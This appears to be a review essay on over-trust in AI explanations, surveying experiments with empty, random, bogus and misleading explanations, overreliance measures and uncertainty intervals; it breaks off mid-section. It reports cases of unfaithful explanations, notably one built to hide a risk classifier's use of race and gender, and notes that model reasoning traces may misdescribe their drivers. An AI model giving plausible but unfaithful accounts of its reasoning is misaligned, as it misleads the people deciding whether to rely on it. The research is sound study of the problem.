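# Over-trust in machine explanations and the case for showing users how uncertain an explanation is

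## What a machine explanation is and what it means to trust one too much

A machine explanation is an AI system's account of why it produced an output. It may be a chart of the inputs that mattered, an example of a similar case or a paragraph of text. The research field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because most current models are opaque even to specialists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell observed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that a modern model can hold millions of interdependent variables, and that conveying this state to a layperson is extremely hard.

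People want explanations for different purposes. Someone whom a bank has turned down wants to know what to change, or wants grounds to contest the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point to Article 86 of the European AI Act, which gives such an applicant, in certain circumstances, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. A doctor or loan officer who receives a model's recommendation must decide whether to follow it, and the hope is that a bad explanation will help her recognize a bad recommendation. The worry is that people will instead believe a false explanation because it sounds right, or accept a wrong answer because it comes with an explanation.

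### One refused loan, explained in several ways

In an invented case, a 32-year-old who earns £30,000 a year and has £4,000 in her account asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her age, income and account balance to estimate a 38% chance that she would repay. The bank requires at least 50%, so the system recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer makes the final decision.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the prediction. Suppose the average applicant scores 60%. The officer's chart might show −15 points for the balance, −9 for income and +2 for age, which add up to the 22-point gap between this applicant and the average. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, divides up a prediction this way. The chart explains only this one prediction and doesn't describe the model's general logic.

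A counterfactual describes a nearby case in which the output would have been different. An example from Wachter and colleagues fits this applicant, who would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. In their general form, a score resulted from certain variables having certain values, and other values would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but there may be several, and the smallest change doesn't help her if it is to something she can't change, such as her age.

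*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a counterfactual as always truthful about the model, because it comes from the model's actual predictions and not from an approximation of them. The applicant can still read too much into it. Günther and colleagues list assumptions that people make about a correct counterfactual, and these apply easily to her case. She will probably assume that £50,000 would do as well as £45,000, and that the figure will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank would ask much the same of other people in her position. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the model. A random forest, a common type of model for tabular data, can have such an irregular boundary between approval and refusal that a further step in the recommended direction brings back the refusal, and she could not tell this from the sentence she received. She is also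 assuming that the bank will keep the same model until she reapplies.

A written reason, such as "Your income is too low," is looser. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) uses a similar line about a credit score to show the difference. Such a reason explains the decision but gives the applicant no target to aim for and no figure she could check.

Suppose finally that the bank gives the application to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Many such models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Here the trace might go through the applicant's outgoings line by line. Users of commercial products rarely see it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appears to be a summary. They distinguish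 both trace and summary from a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes after the answer exists. A trace is written before the answer, but it may misdescribe what drove the result. A summary may also leave out parts of the trace, and a post-hoc explanation may come from a different model.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible when people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. They described a hypothetical system that processes a text and highlights certain words as the ones that mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users do better with these highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation signals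 an error, even though every highlight is false as a description of how the system works.

A user's success with an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. People's opinions cannot settle the question either, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly decisive words and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses some information.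 They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

Some uses leave little room for error. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

### The advice and the explanation of the advice

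The loan officer receives advice to refuse the loan, along with an explanation that low savings and a low income pulled the model's score down. The advice is right if the applicant would have failed to repay, and the explanation is right if it accurately describes the model. One can be right when the other is wrong. For example, a model can correctly advise refusal mainly because of the applicant's age, while the explanation includes only her income.

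*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, describes two ways an explanation can fail the person making a decision. A poor explanation can lead them to reject correct advice, or a persuasive one can lead them to accept wrong advice, which the manifesto describes as perhaps the worse failure. Over-trust can take some form, though, in all four combinations of correct or wrong advice with a poor or persuasive explanation.

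| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | The officer refuses, correctly. Over-trust means reading more into the explanation than it contains, such as treating £45,000 as a safe income for every applicant. | The officer refuses, correctly, but comes away with a false belief about the model. The cost arrives later, with applicants for whom the hidden factor leads to a wrong score. |
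| Wrong advice | The flaw is in plain view, for instance a heavy penalty for age. Over-trust means taking the presence of a reason for a good reason, and refusing anyway. | The officer accepts a wrong answer along with a false account of it. If the account is plausible, nothing on her screen warns her. |

Anyone who only counts good and bad decisions will miss the top row, because there the officer does what she should.

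### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes its distinction between trust and reliance from John Lee and Katrina See, who defined trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Reliance is what people do with a system's advice, so researchers can observe it directly. They count how often users follow the advice or, when the answer is a number such as a price, measure how far users move their first estimate towards the system's.

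A user's attitude towards a system need not match their behaviour. An officer with forty files and only an hour to spare may go along with a system she doubts. A colleague who rates the same system highly may overrule it because she knows the applicant's line of work. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task among the factors that affect whether attitude leads to behaviour, and they warn against inferring either from a measurement of the other.

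The goal is to calibrate trust rather than simply raise it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) draw this distinction in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, where calibrating trust means helping people tell the predictions they can trust from those they should not. The behavioural counterpart is appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026) of how researchers measure such reliance, describes it as following the advice when it is right and only then.

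### Two measures that can disagree

Overreliance is the habit of accepting an AI's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong, in the plain wording of Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a frequency, which gives the formula:

overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

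Palod and colleagues call this quantity "misjudgment" and put another beside it, false trust:

false trust = wrong advice accepted ÷ all advice accepted

The two fractions have the same numerator, but their different denominators are enough to reverse a comparison. For example, two users might each receive 100 pieces of advice, 50 right and 50 wrong.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
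| Wrong advice accepted | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Overreliance | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| False trust | 25 ÷ 65 = 38% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |

B is the more careful user when measured by overreliance, but A is more careful when measured by false trust. The rows above show that B accepts 40% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which is no better than choosing at random. B looks careful on the first measure only because B accepts so little advice of any kind. A accepts more wrong advice but can to some extent tell good advice from bad.

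False trust can also be misleading. A user who accepts only one piece of advice, and happens to pick a right one, scores a perfect 0% despite rejecting 49 other right pieces. The score also depends on the quality of the system. If only 10 of the 100 pieces of advice were wrong and A accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, A would accept 72 right pieces and 5 wrong ones. False trust would fall from 38% to about 6%, while overreliance would stay at 50%. A low false-trust score may therefore be due entirely to a good system rather than to the user's judgment. Neither measure means much unless we also know how much right advice the user accepted.

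Published percentages for overreliance may measure different things, because not all of them come from the formula above. Raees and Papangelis give a version for experiments in which people decide, see the advice and then decide again. It counts the correct first decisions that users changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides by the number of cases in which user and system initially disagreed. If an officer meant to refuse a sound applicant before the system wrongly advised her to refuse, the formula above counts her as overreliant, but the two-step version leaves her out because the advice did not change her decision.

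Overreliance may come from a mistaken belief. Algorithmic overconfidence is a user's belief that a system, or its explanation, is more reliable than it is. The term does not refer to how confident the machine sounds. If the officer thinks that 80 in 100 recommendations are right but only 50 are, she is overconfident about the advice by 30 percentage points. She could also be overconfident about the charts if she wrongly believes that they nearly always name the factor that mattered most. But overreliance does not require either belief. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If so, a tired officer may accept advice she doesn't much trust, and correcting her beliefs would change little.

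### An interval around an explanation

An interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off the estimate could be. A pollster who asks 1,000 voters and finds 52% in favour of a proposal will report something like 49% to 55%. Across many polls, ranges calculated in the usual way would contain the true figure about 95% of the time. A wider range means the pollster knows less about the true figure.

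The numbers in a feature attribution are also estimates, and each can have an interval. Say the applicant's chart showed −15 points for her account balance, with a range from −18 to −12, and −9 points for her income, with a range from −21 to +3. The claim about her balance looks solid, but her income may have hurt her more than her balance did, or even helped her slightly. Two plain bars would not show this uncertainty, and neither would the statement "your income is too low." It is harder to decide how wide the ranges should be, because explanation uncertainty has several sources and an interval reflects only those included in its calculation.

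Many systems already display a confidence score, which Zhang and colleagues put in everyday terms as how many times out of 10 the system is correct on similar people. That score indicates how reliable the advice is, while the ranges on the chart show how uncertain the explanation is. The ranges could be narrow even when the recommendation is little better than a guess.

Do people over-trust machine explanations, and if so, under what conditions? If the officer's chart showed its intervals, would she become less overconfident, or would she take the narrow range around the account balance as a sign that the refusal itself was sound?

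## Experiments in which the explanation itself was wrong, random or empty

Researchers can test whether people over-trust explanations by keeping a system's advice the same and replacing its explanation with one that is empty, random or false. Users who treat explanations as evidence about the system should then rate the explanation lower, trust the system less or follow its advice less often. These reactions don't always occur together, and experiments disagree partly because researchers measured different ones.

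### Empty and invented reasons

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues reported an experiment in which a researcher asked to use a library photocopier ahead of other people. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. People were more discerning when the researcher had more pages to copy.

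Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same approach with software. They call an explanation placebic when it has the form of a reason but carries no information. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended a salad for lunch, alongside two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account." The other ten saw real explanations, which described what the app calculated from these details and how certain it was of a recommendation.

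Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. Eight people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

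Eiband and colleagues had only ten people in each group, and they describe their results without testing them statistically. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a split at least as uneven as none against four would occur about 9% of the time if the explanations made no difference. The placebic text shown at lunchtime also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The group without explanations never saw that promise, so some of the salad-eaters may have responded to it rather than to the empty reason that followed. The salad also wasn't bad advice for someone trying to lose weight, so the experiment shows that empty reasons may raise trust but not that they lead people into mistakes.

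In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 participants to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, going by the lyrics and 20 seconds of music. Participants then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of them also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the prediction came about. To produce them, the researchers picked a line of each song at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain.

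When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average, whether or not they saw explanations. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't. The group with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. But only 31 people answered the trust questionnaire, and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that bogus explanations raise trust while lowering reliance. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to switch.

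Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, 16 called them plausible to some degree, though five of these thought the AI had too little information for the task. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, even though participants knew the AI worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

### Highlights in the wrong place

Highlights are easier to falsify than written explanations, because a researcher can move them to other words without changing anything else. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did this with tweets. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same 15 again with a classifier's label beside each one. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Some groups saw the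 four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. The nine groups had 286 valid participants in total, or about 32 each.

To check that the faithful highlights were faithful, the researchers cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words. The most accurate classifier gave the same label as it had for the full tweet in 98% of cases, compared with 74% when the four words were the random ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the random highlights carried some information, presumably because four words are more than a quarter of a typical tweet.

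Papenmeier and her co-authors measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They also measured how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Correct label dropped for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
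| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Reported trust and behaviour gave conflicting evidence on whether people could tell faithful highlights from random ones. With the 97% classifier, both groups reported the same trust, which suggests that they couldn't tell, yet people followed the classifier into error twice as often when the highlights were faithful. With the 76% classifier, people reported significantly less trust when the highlights were random, but they followed the classifier into error about as often as with faithful ones. Random highlights did make them more willing to drop a wrong label that the classifier shared, which they did 19% of the time, compared with 9% with faithful highlights.

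The 36% is less alarming than it looks, even though it came with highlights that accurately described the classifier. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had about one chance to be misled. In a group of 32, this means eleven or twelve people were misled once, compared with about five with random highlights and two with none. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable. The questionnaire results were more consistent. Every group with a more accurate classifier reported more trust than every group with a less accurate one, whatever the highlights, and adding highlights never raised reported trust.

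Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a much larger trial, with 1,058 people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants guessed the ages of people in photographs, in most conditions with a model's prediction in front of them. Some also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay that is supposed to mark the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. All the predictions came from the same model, and only the maps differed:

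- The strong maps came from the model that made the prediction, and they centred on the eyes and the lines of the face.
- The spurious maps came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness gave away the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- The random maps had nothing to do with the photograph. They put a patch of colour somewhere near the edge of the image.

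Afterwards participants rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. The strong maps scored 5.37, the spurious maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71, so even a map that left out the face altogether scored above the midpoint. The wording of the question may have raised its score. Participants were asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and a red patch on a wall can be easy to understand without being a reasonable explanation.

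Chu and her colleagues measured trust by how far a person's guess was from the model's prediction. The distance was about 3.7 years for people who saw the prediction without a map. The maps changed this distance as follows, where a negative number means that guesses were closer to the model's prediction.

| Map | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.4 years | −1.1 to +0.4 |
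| Spurious | +0.5 years | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| Random | +0.5 years | −0.3 to +1.5 |

Every interval includes zero, so Chu and colleagues report that faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust. The intervals are too wide to show that the quality of the map made no difference. The random maps may have moved people's guesses 1.5 years further from the model's, a 40% increase on the usual distance, or slightly closer. The researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of one year, so it could easily miss an effect of half a year. All three estimates also lean in the direction expected if people did notice the faults. The trial does rule out a collapse in trust, in which people see a map that highlights the wall and stop using the model.

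Even a firm null result on this measure would be weak evidence of over-trust. Seeing the prediction cut people's average error from 10.0 years to 8.4, so it was sensible to keep using the predictions even when the map made no sense. Some participants described doing this. One person who saw random maps thought that the model was poor at recognizing faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Another, in the group with spurious maps, called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". The generous ratings are better evidence that many other participants didn't notice the flaws, or didn't mind them.

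*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on the other side. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs labelled by a simulated system that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. One group saw highlights on features that help identify the animal, such as the eyes, ears and snout. Another saw them on the background or on nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw none. The students then predicted whether the system would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

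Students who had seen the meaningless highlights expected significantly fewer correct answers than either of the other groups, at both levels of accuracy. The effect was large, with the type of explanation accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in how far people misjudged the system. Their percentage estimates were also significantly lower than those of students who saw no highlights. Meaningful highlights didn't improve students' opinion of the system compared with no highlights, which suggests that a good-looking explanation doesn't necessarily increase trust, even though a bad one can reduce it.

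However, the students who noticed underrated their system's accuracy, even though they had watched it label 40 pictures and it was exactly as accurate as everyone else's. Nourani and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be meaningless to people but correct about the model, since a classifier may actually use the grass behind the dog. The students were reacting to how implausible the highlights looked, so they would presumably have accepted a false explanation that highlighted the dog's ears.

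### A false explanation with nothing visibly wrong

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a misleading explanation of a classifier on experts in law and criminal justice. The classifier labelled defendants as risky or not risky, and it used race and gender, which the experts considered unacceptable. The explanation left out both and listed factors that experts expect to see, such as earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

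Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the rules that it actually used. Lakkaraju and Bastani conclude that the experts' decisions depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The experts were right to check for these, and when they didn't find them, they naturally trusted the classifier. Comparing the explanation with the classifier's decisions would probably not have helped, because the researchers had designed such explanations to reproduce those decisions closely.

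The experts gave their opinion of a classifier but did not use it to decide any cases, so the result is about trust and does not show how much they would have relied on its individual recommendations. It is still the clearest demonstration that expertise in the subject doesn't protect a reader from being misled by a false explanation of the model.

### Wrong explanations of right advice

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave people correct advice with wrong explanations, then tested them without the AI. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. After a short test, participants classified twelve buildings with or without help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, then six more on their own. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

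Each of the four groups had 40 people, and any advice they received was correct. A wrong explanation didn't fit the style the AI had named. For example, it might point to Art Deco features in a building the AI had correctly called Art Nouveau. These explanations were wrong about architecture, which is a different fault from misdescribing how the model reached its answer.

| Group | Correct with AI available | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
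|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people shown wrong explanations made mistakes on 14% of buildings, compared with 7.5% for people shown correct ones. The AI's advice was always right, so each mistake meant going against it. Some participants may have taken the mismatch between explanation and label as a warning. Others may have believed the explanation over the label and picked the style it described, which would be both over-trust in the explanation and under-reliance on the advice. The totals don't show how many mistakes came from each.

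After the AI was removed, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine percentage points lower than people who had seen correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues treat this difference as significant, but the p-value was .085 and they used a threshold of .10 instead of the usual .05. People who had seen wrong explanations did not differ significantly from those who had seen advice alone, and they still did better than people who had never had an AI. At most, the wrong explanations taught people less than correct ones would have.

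The written descriptions come closer to showing harm. People given wrong explanations had the lowest score of any group, significantly below people who received only advice. But the difference between them and the group with no AI could easily be due to chance, and a language model marked the descriptions. It is plausible that wrong explanations impair later reasoning, which matters for anyone who learns from a machine on the job, but the finding rests on a few modest differences.

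Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, found a larger effect on immediate accuracy. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations. In one, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd one out, but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

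Students did significantly worse on puzzles where the right answer came with a misleading explanation than on puzzles where it came with a sound one. Their confidence didn't differ significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues interpret as a sign that the students suspected nothing. If so, the lower scores are odd, because the students only needed to accept the correct answer they were shown. The misleading and sound explanations also went with different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. The weakest students lost more accuracy than the strongest.

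That last result agrees with a bird identification study by Morrison and colleagues (2024), who call explanations imperfect when they may not fit the AI's prediction. According to Spitzer and colleagues, such explanations misled people with no prior knowledge of birds into relying on the AI inappropriately. Cabitza and colleagues add that experts were less affected.

### When people notice

These experiments differ most clearly in whether users already knew enough to see the flaw. Anyone can see that a highlight on the grass is a poor reason for calling an animal a dog, and experts can spot a feature that doesn't belong to a bird. But only someone who already knew the model could tell that a list of rules left out its use of race, or that a researcher had chosen a sentence about a song at random.

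Yet a visible flaw doesn't always make people distrust an explanation. People know that the wall behind someone doesn't reveal that person's age, but they still gave the random heat maps 4.71 out of 7. Part of the difference from the cat-and-dog study may be how much attention people paid. Nourani's students had to rate the highlights on each of the 40 pictures that had them. Chu's participants were told to consider the map, but they rated the maps only once, at the end. They also had more reason to keep using the model, because guessing ages is harder than telling a cat from a dog. People who can't do a task well alone may take a system's answer even if they think less of the system.

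How often the system errs may also matter. In the tweet experiment, random highlights lowered reported trust compared with faithful ones when the classifier was right 76% of the time, but not when it was right 97% of the time. Perhaps people examine the reasons only after they have seen a few errors. Nourani and colleagues found no such pattern between 70% and 95% accuracy, but with about ten students in each condition they could have missed it. None of these experiments separately varied how visible the flaw was, how much attention people paid and how difficult the task was, so it is unclear which matters most.

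## Experiments in which charts, highlights or examples accompanied wrong predictions

An accurate explanation of wrong advice should help people catch the mistake, as when the loan officer's chart shows a heavy penalty for age. Researchers have tested this with apartment prices, product reviews, mazes and medical cases. In most of these experiments, all participants get the same predictions, including some wrong ones, but only some participants get an explanation.

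### An apartment with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw how the model calculated them. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and one version also used six other facts about the apartment.

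The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, as anyone who could see the model's figure for bathrooms could have worked out. Yet these people stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

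People who could see inside the two-input version of the model were better than the other participants at guessing what it would predict, so the problem wasn't a failure to understand the model.

The invented apartment had no true price, so the researchers could measure only how far people moved from the prediction. They also used a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who could see inside the model made larger errors on this apartment than people who couldn't, and people with no model made smaller errors than both groups. But the distance from the model's prediction didn't differ significantly between people who could see inside the model and people who couldn't.

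Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues considered two reasons for the result. One is anchoring, in which a number already on the screen pulls a person's next estimate toward it. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate while their earlier guess was still visible. People who could see inside the model accurately guessed its prediction, which was far too high. People who couldn't see inside it guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and that lower guess may have pulled their final estimates down.

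The other reason is information overload, since people busy with the model's figures may not look closely at the apartment. In a fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step and showed half the participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see inside the model again stayed closer to its prediction, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant.

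This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it, since a red warning that identifies the problem would make almost anyone think again. The fourth experiment also used only the two-input version, so if people were overloaded, very few numbers were enough to overload them.

### Highlights on a misleading sentence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that earlier experiments had made explanations look better than they were. The AI in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often improved their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

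Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Each set had 50 reviews, and the AI was right about 42 of them. A third task used questions from a law school admission test, with written arguments as explanations. Everyone who had an AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. Each condition had about 100 people. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by following the AI every time.

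On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, and those shown the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%. Adding highlights made no significant difference to overall accuracy (88%), but it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The written arguments had the same two effects on the law questions.

For example, an AI might wrongly label a review as positive when it opens with praise but ends with complaints, and highlight the opening sentence. The reader may look at that sentence first, see that it is positive, and stop before reaching the complaints. Even if the highlight accurately shows what the model relied on, it draws the reader away from the evidence against the model's answer.

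Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting the strongest evidence for the opposite answer. In one version, they did so only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. The AI was still correct on 18 of the 25 lower-confidence reviews, so people who simply became more suspicious were likely to lose more correct answers than they gained.

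On the book reviews, however, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes unaided, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious errors learned to rely on it less, even when its explanations were convincing.

### Answers that people can't check

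People are less likely to catch an error when they know little about the task. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 people to predict whether someone was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. Each person did eight cases from two of the three topics. They gave an answer, saw a prediction they believed came from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The predictions were random, and the researchers had chosen cases so that half were wrong.

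Some participants also saw explanations, which a program had built to make each prediction look as good as possible. The program searched past records for the cases most similar to the one on the screen and calculated what share had the predicted outcome. If the share was at least 60%, the explanation stated it, for example, that 86% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. Otherwise, the program produced a counterfactual. Neither kind of explanation described how the prediction system worked, because that system had used none of this information.

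When people's first answer differed from the prediction, their odds of switching to the prediction were about 2.2 times as high if they saw an explanation. The 95% interval runs from just above 1 to about 4.6, so the true effect could be small. People who had no confidence in their first answer switched in about 87% of cases with an explanation and 71% without. Confident people switched in 14% of cases with an explanation and 10% without. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and raised their reported trust in the system.

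Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that explanations can create unwarranted trust when people can't judge the answers for themselves. But their measure of switching combines right and wrong predictions. Because the percentages came from real records, the explanations also contained some useful information, even though the predictions did not. Four of the six percentage explanations came with a correct prediction, compared with two of the six counterfactuals. Someone who found the percentages more persuasive was therefore responding to real evidence, and the overall rate of switching doesn't show how many people did this.

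Their result also differs from that of the Eurovision experiment, in which made-up explanations did not increase switching. People may find a percentage from health records more convincing than a remark about a song lyric. The Eurovision experiment was also half the size, so it may have missed an effect.

Examples can be especially persuasive to people who can't check an answer. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, recruited 1,200 people to tell apart three species of wild bee that differ mainly in the colour and fuzziness of their bodies. An AI helped with ten of the pictures. Two groups saw concept-based explanations, which marked visual features green or red depending on whether they were relevant. Two other groups saw the three training pictures most similar to the one they were judging, chosen from those the AI had classified the same way.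 These four groups also saw the AI's confidence.

| Shown with the prediction | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Confidence only | 52% |
| Concepts, first method | 48% |
| Concepts, second method | 45% |
| Similar pictures, first method | 63% |
| Similar pictures, second method | 69% |

Similar pictures probably had this effect because they look like independent confirmation. If the AI mistakes one species for another, it can still find three pictures of the wrong species that resemble the bee on the screen, so a beginner sees four bees that look alike. Some of the agreement would have happened without the AI, since a person choosing at random among three species would match a wrong prediction a third of the time. But that applies to every group, so it can't explain the gap between similar pictures and concepts. The explanations made no noticeable difference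 to people's accuracy across all the pictures.

### Clinicians with biased or mistaken advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States would notice bad AI recommendations. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without AI predictions, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own.

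Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). Explanations were therefore not an effective safeguard against the harm from biased predictions, but these results don't show that they added to it.

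The type of explanation may be part of the reason. Jabbour and colleagues used image-based explanations, which can mark where in an image a model found its evidence. These marks are little help against a bias that isn't tied to any part of the image, such as a tendency to favor one diagnosis for older patients.

A 2022 experiment compared two types of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses. Each of 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight cases with simulated advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the suggested diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with their patient's.

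| | Correct with boxes | Correct with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

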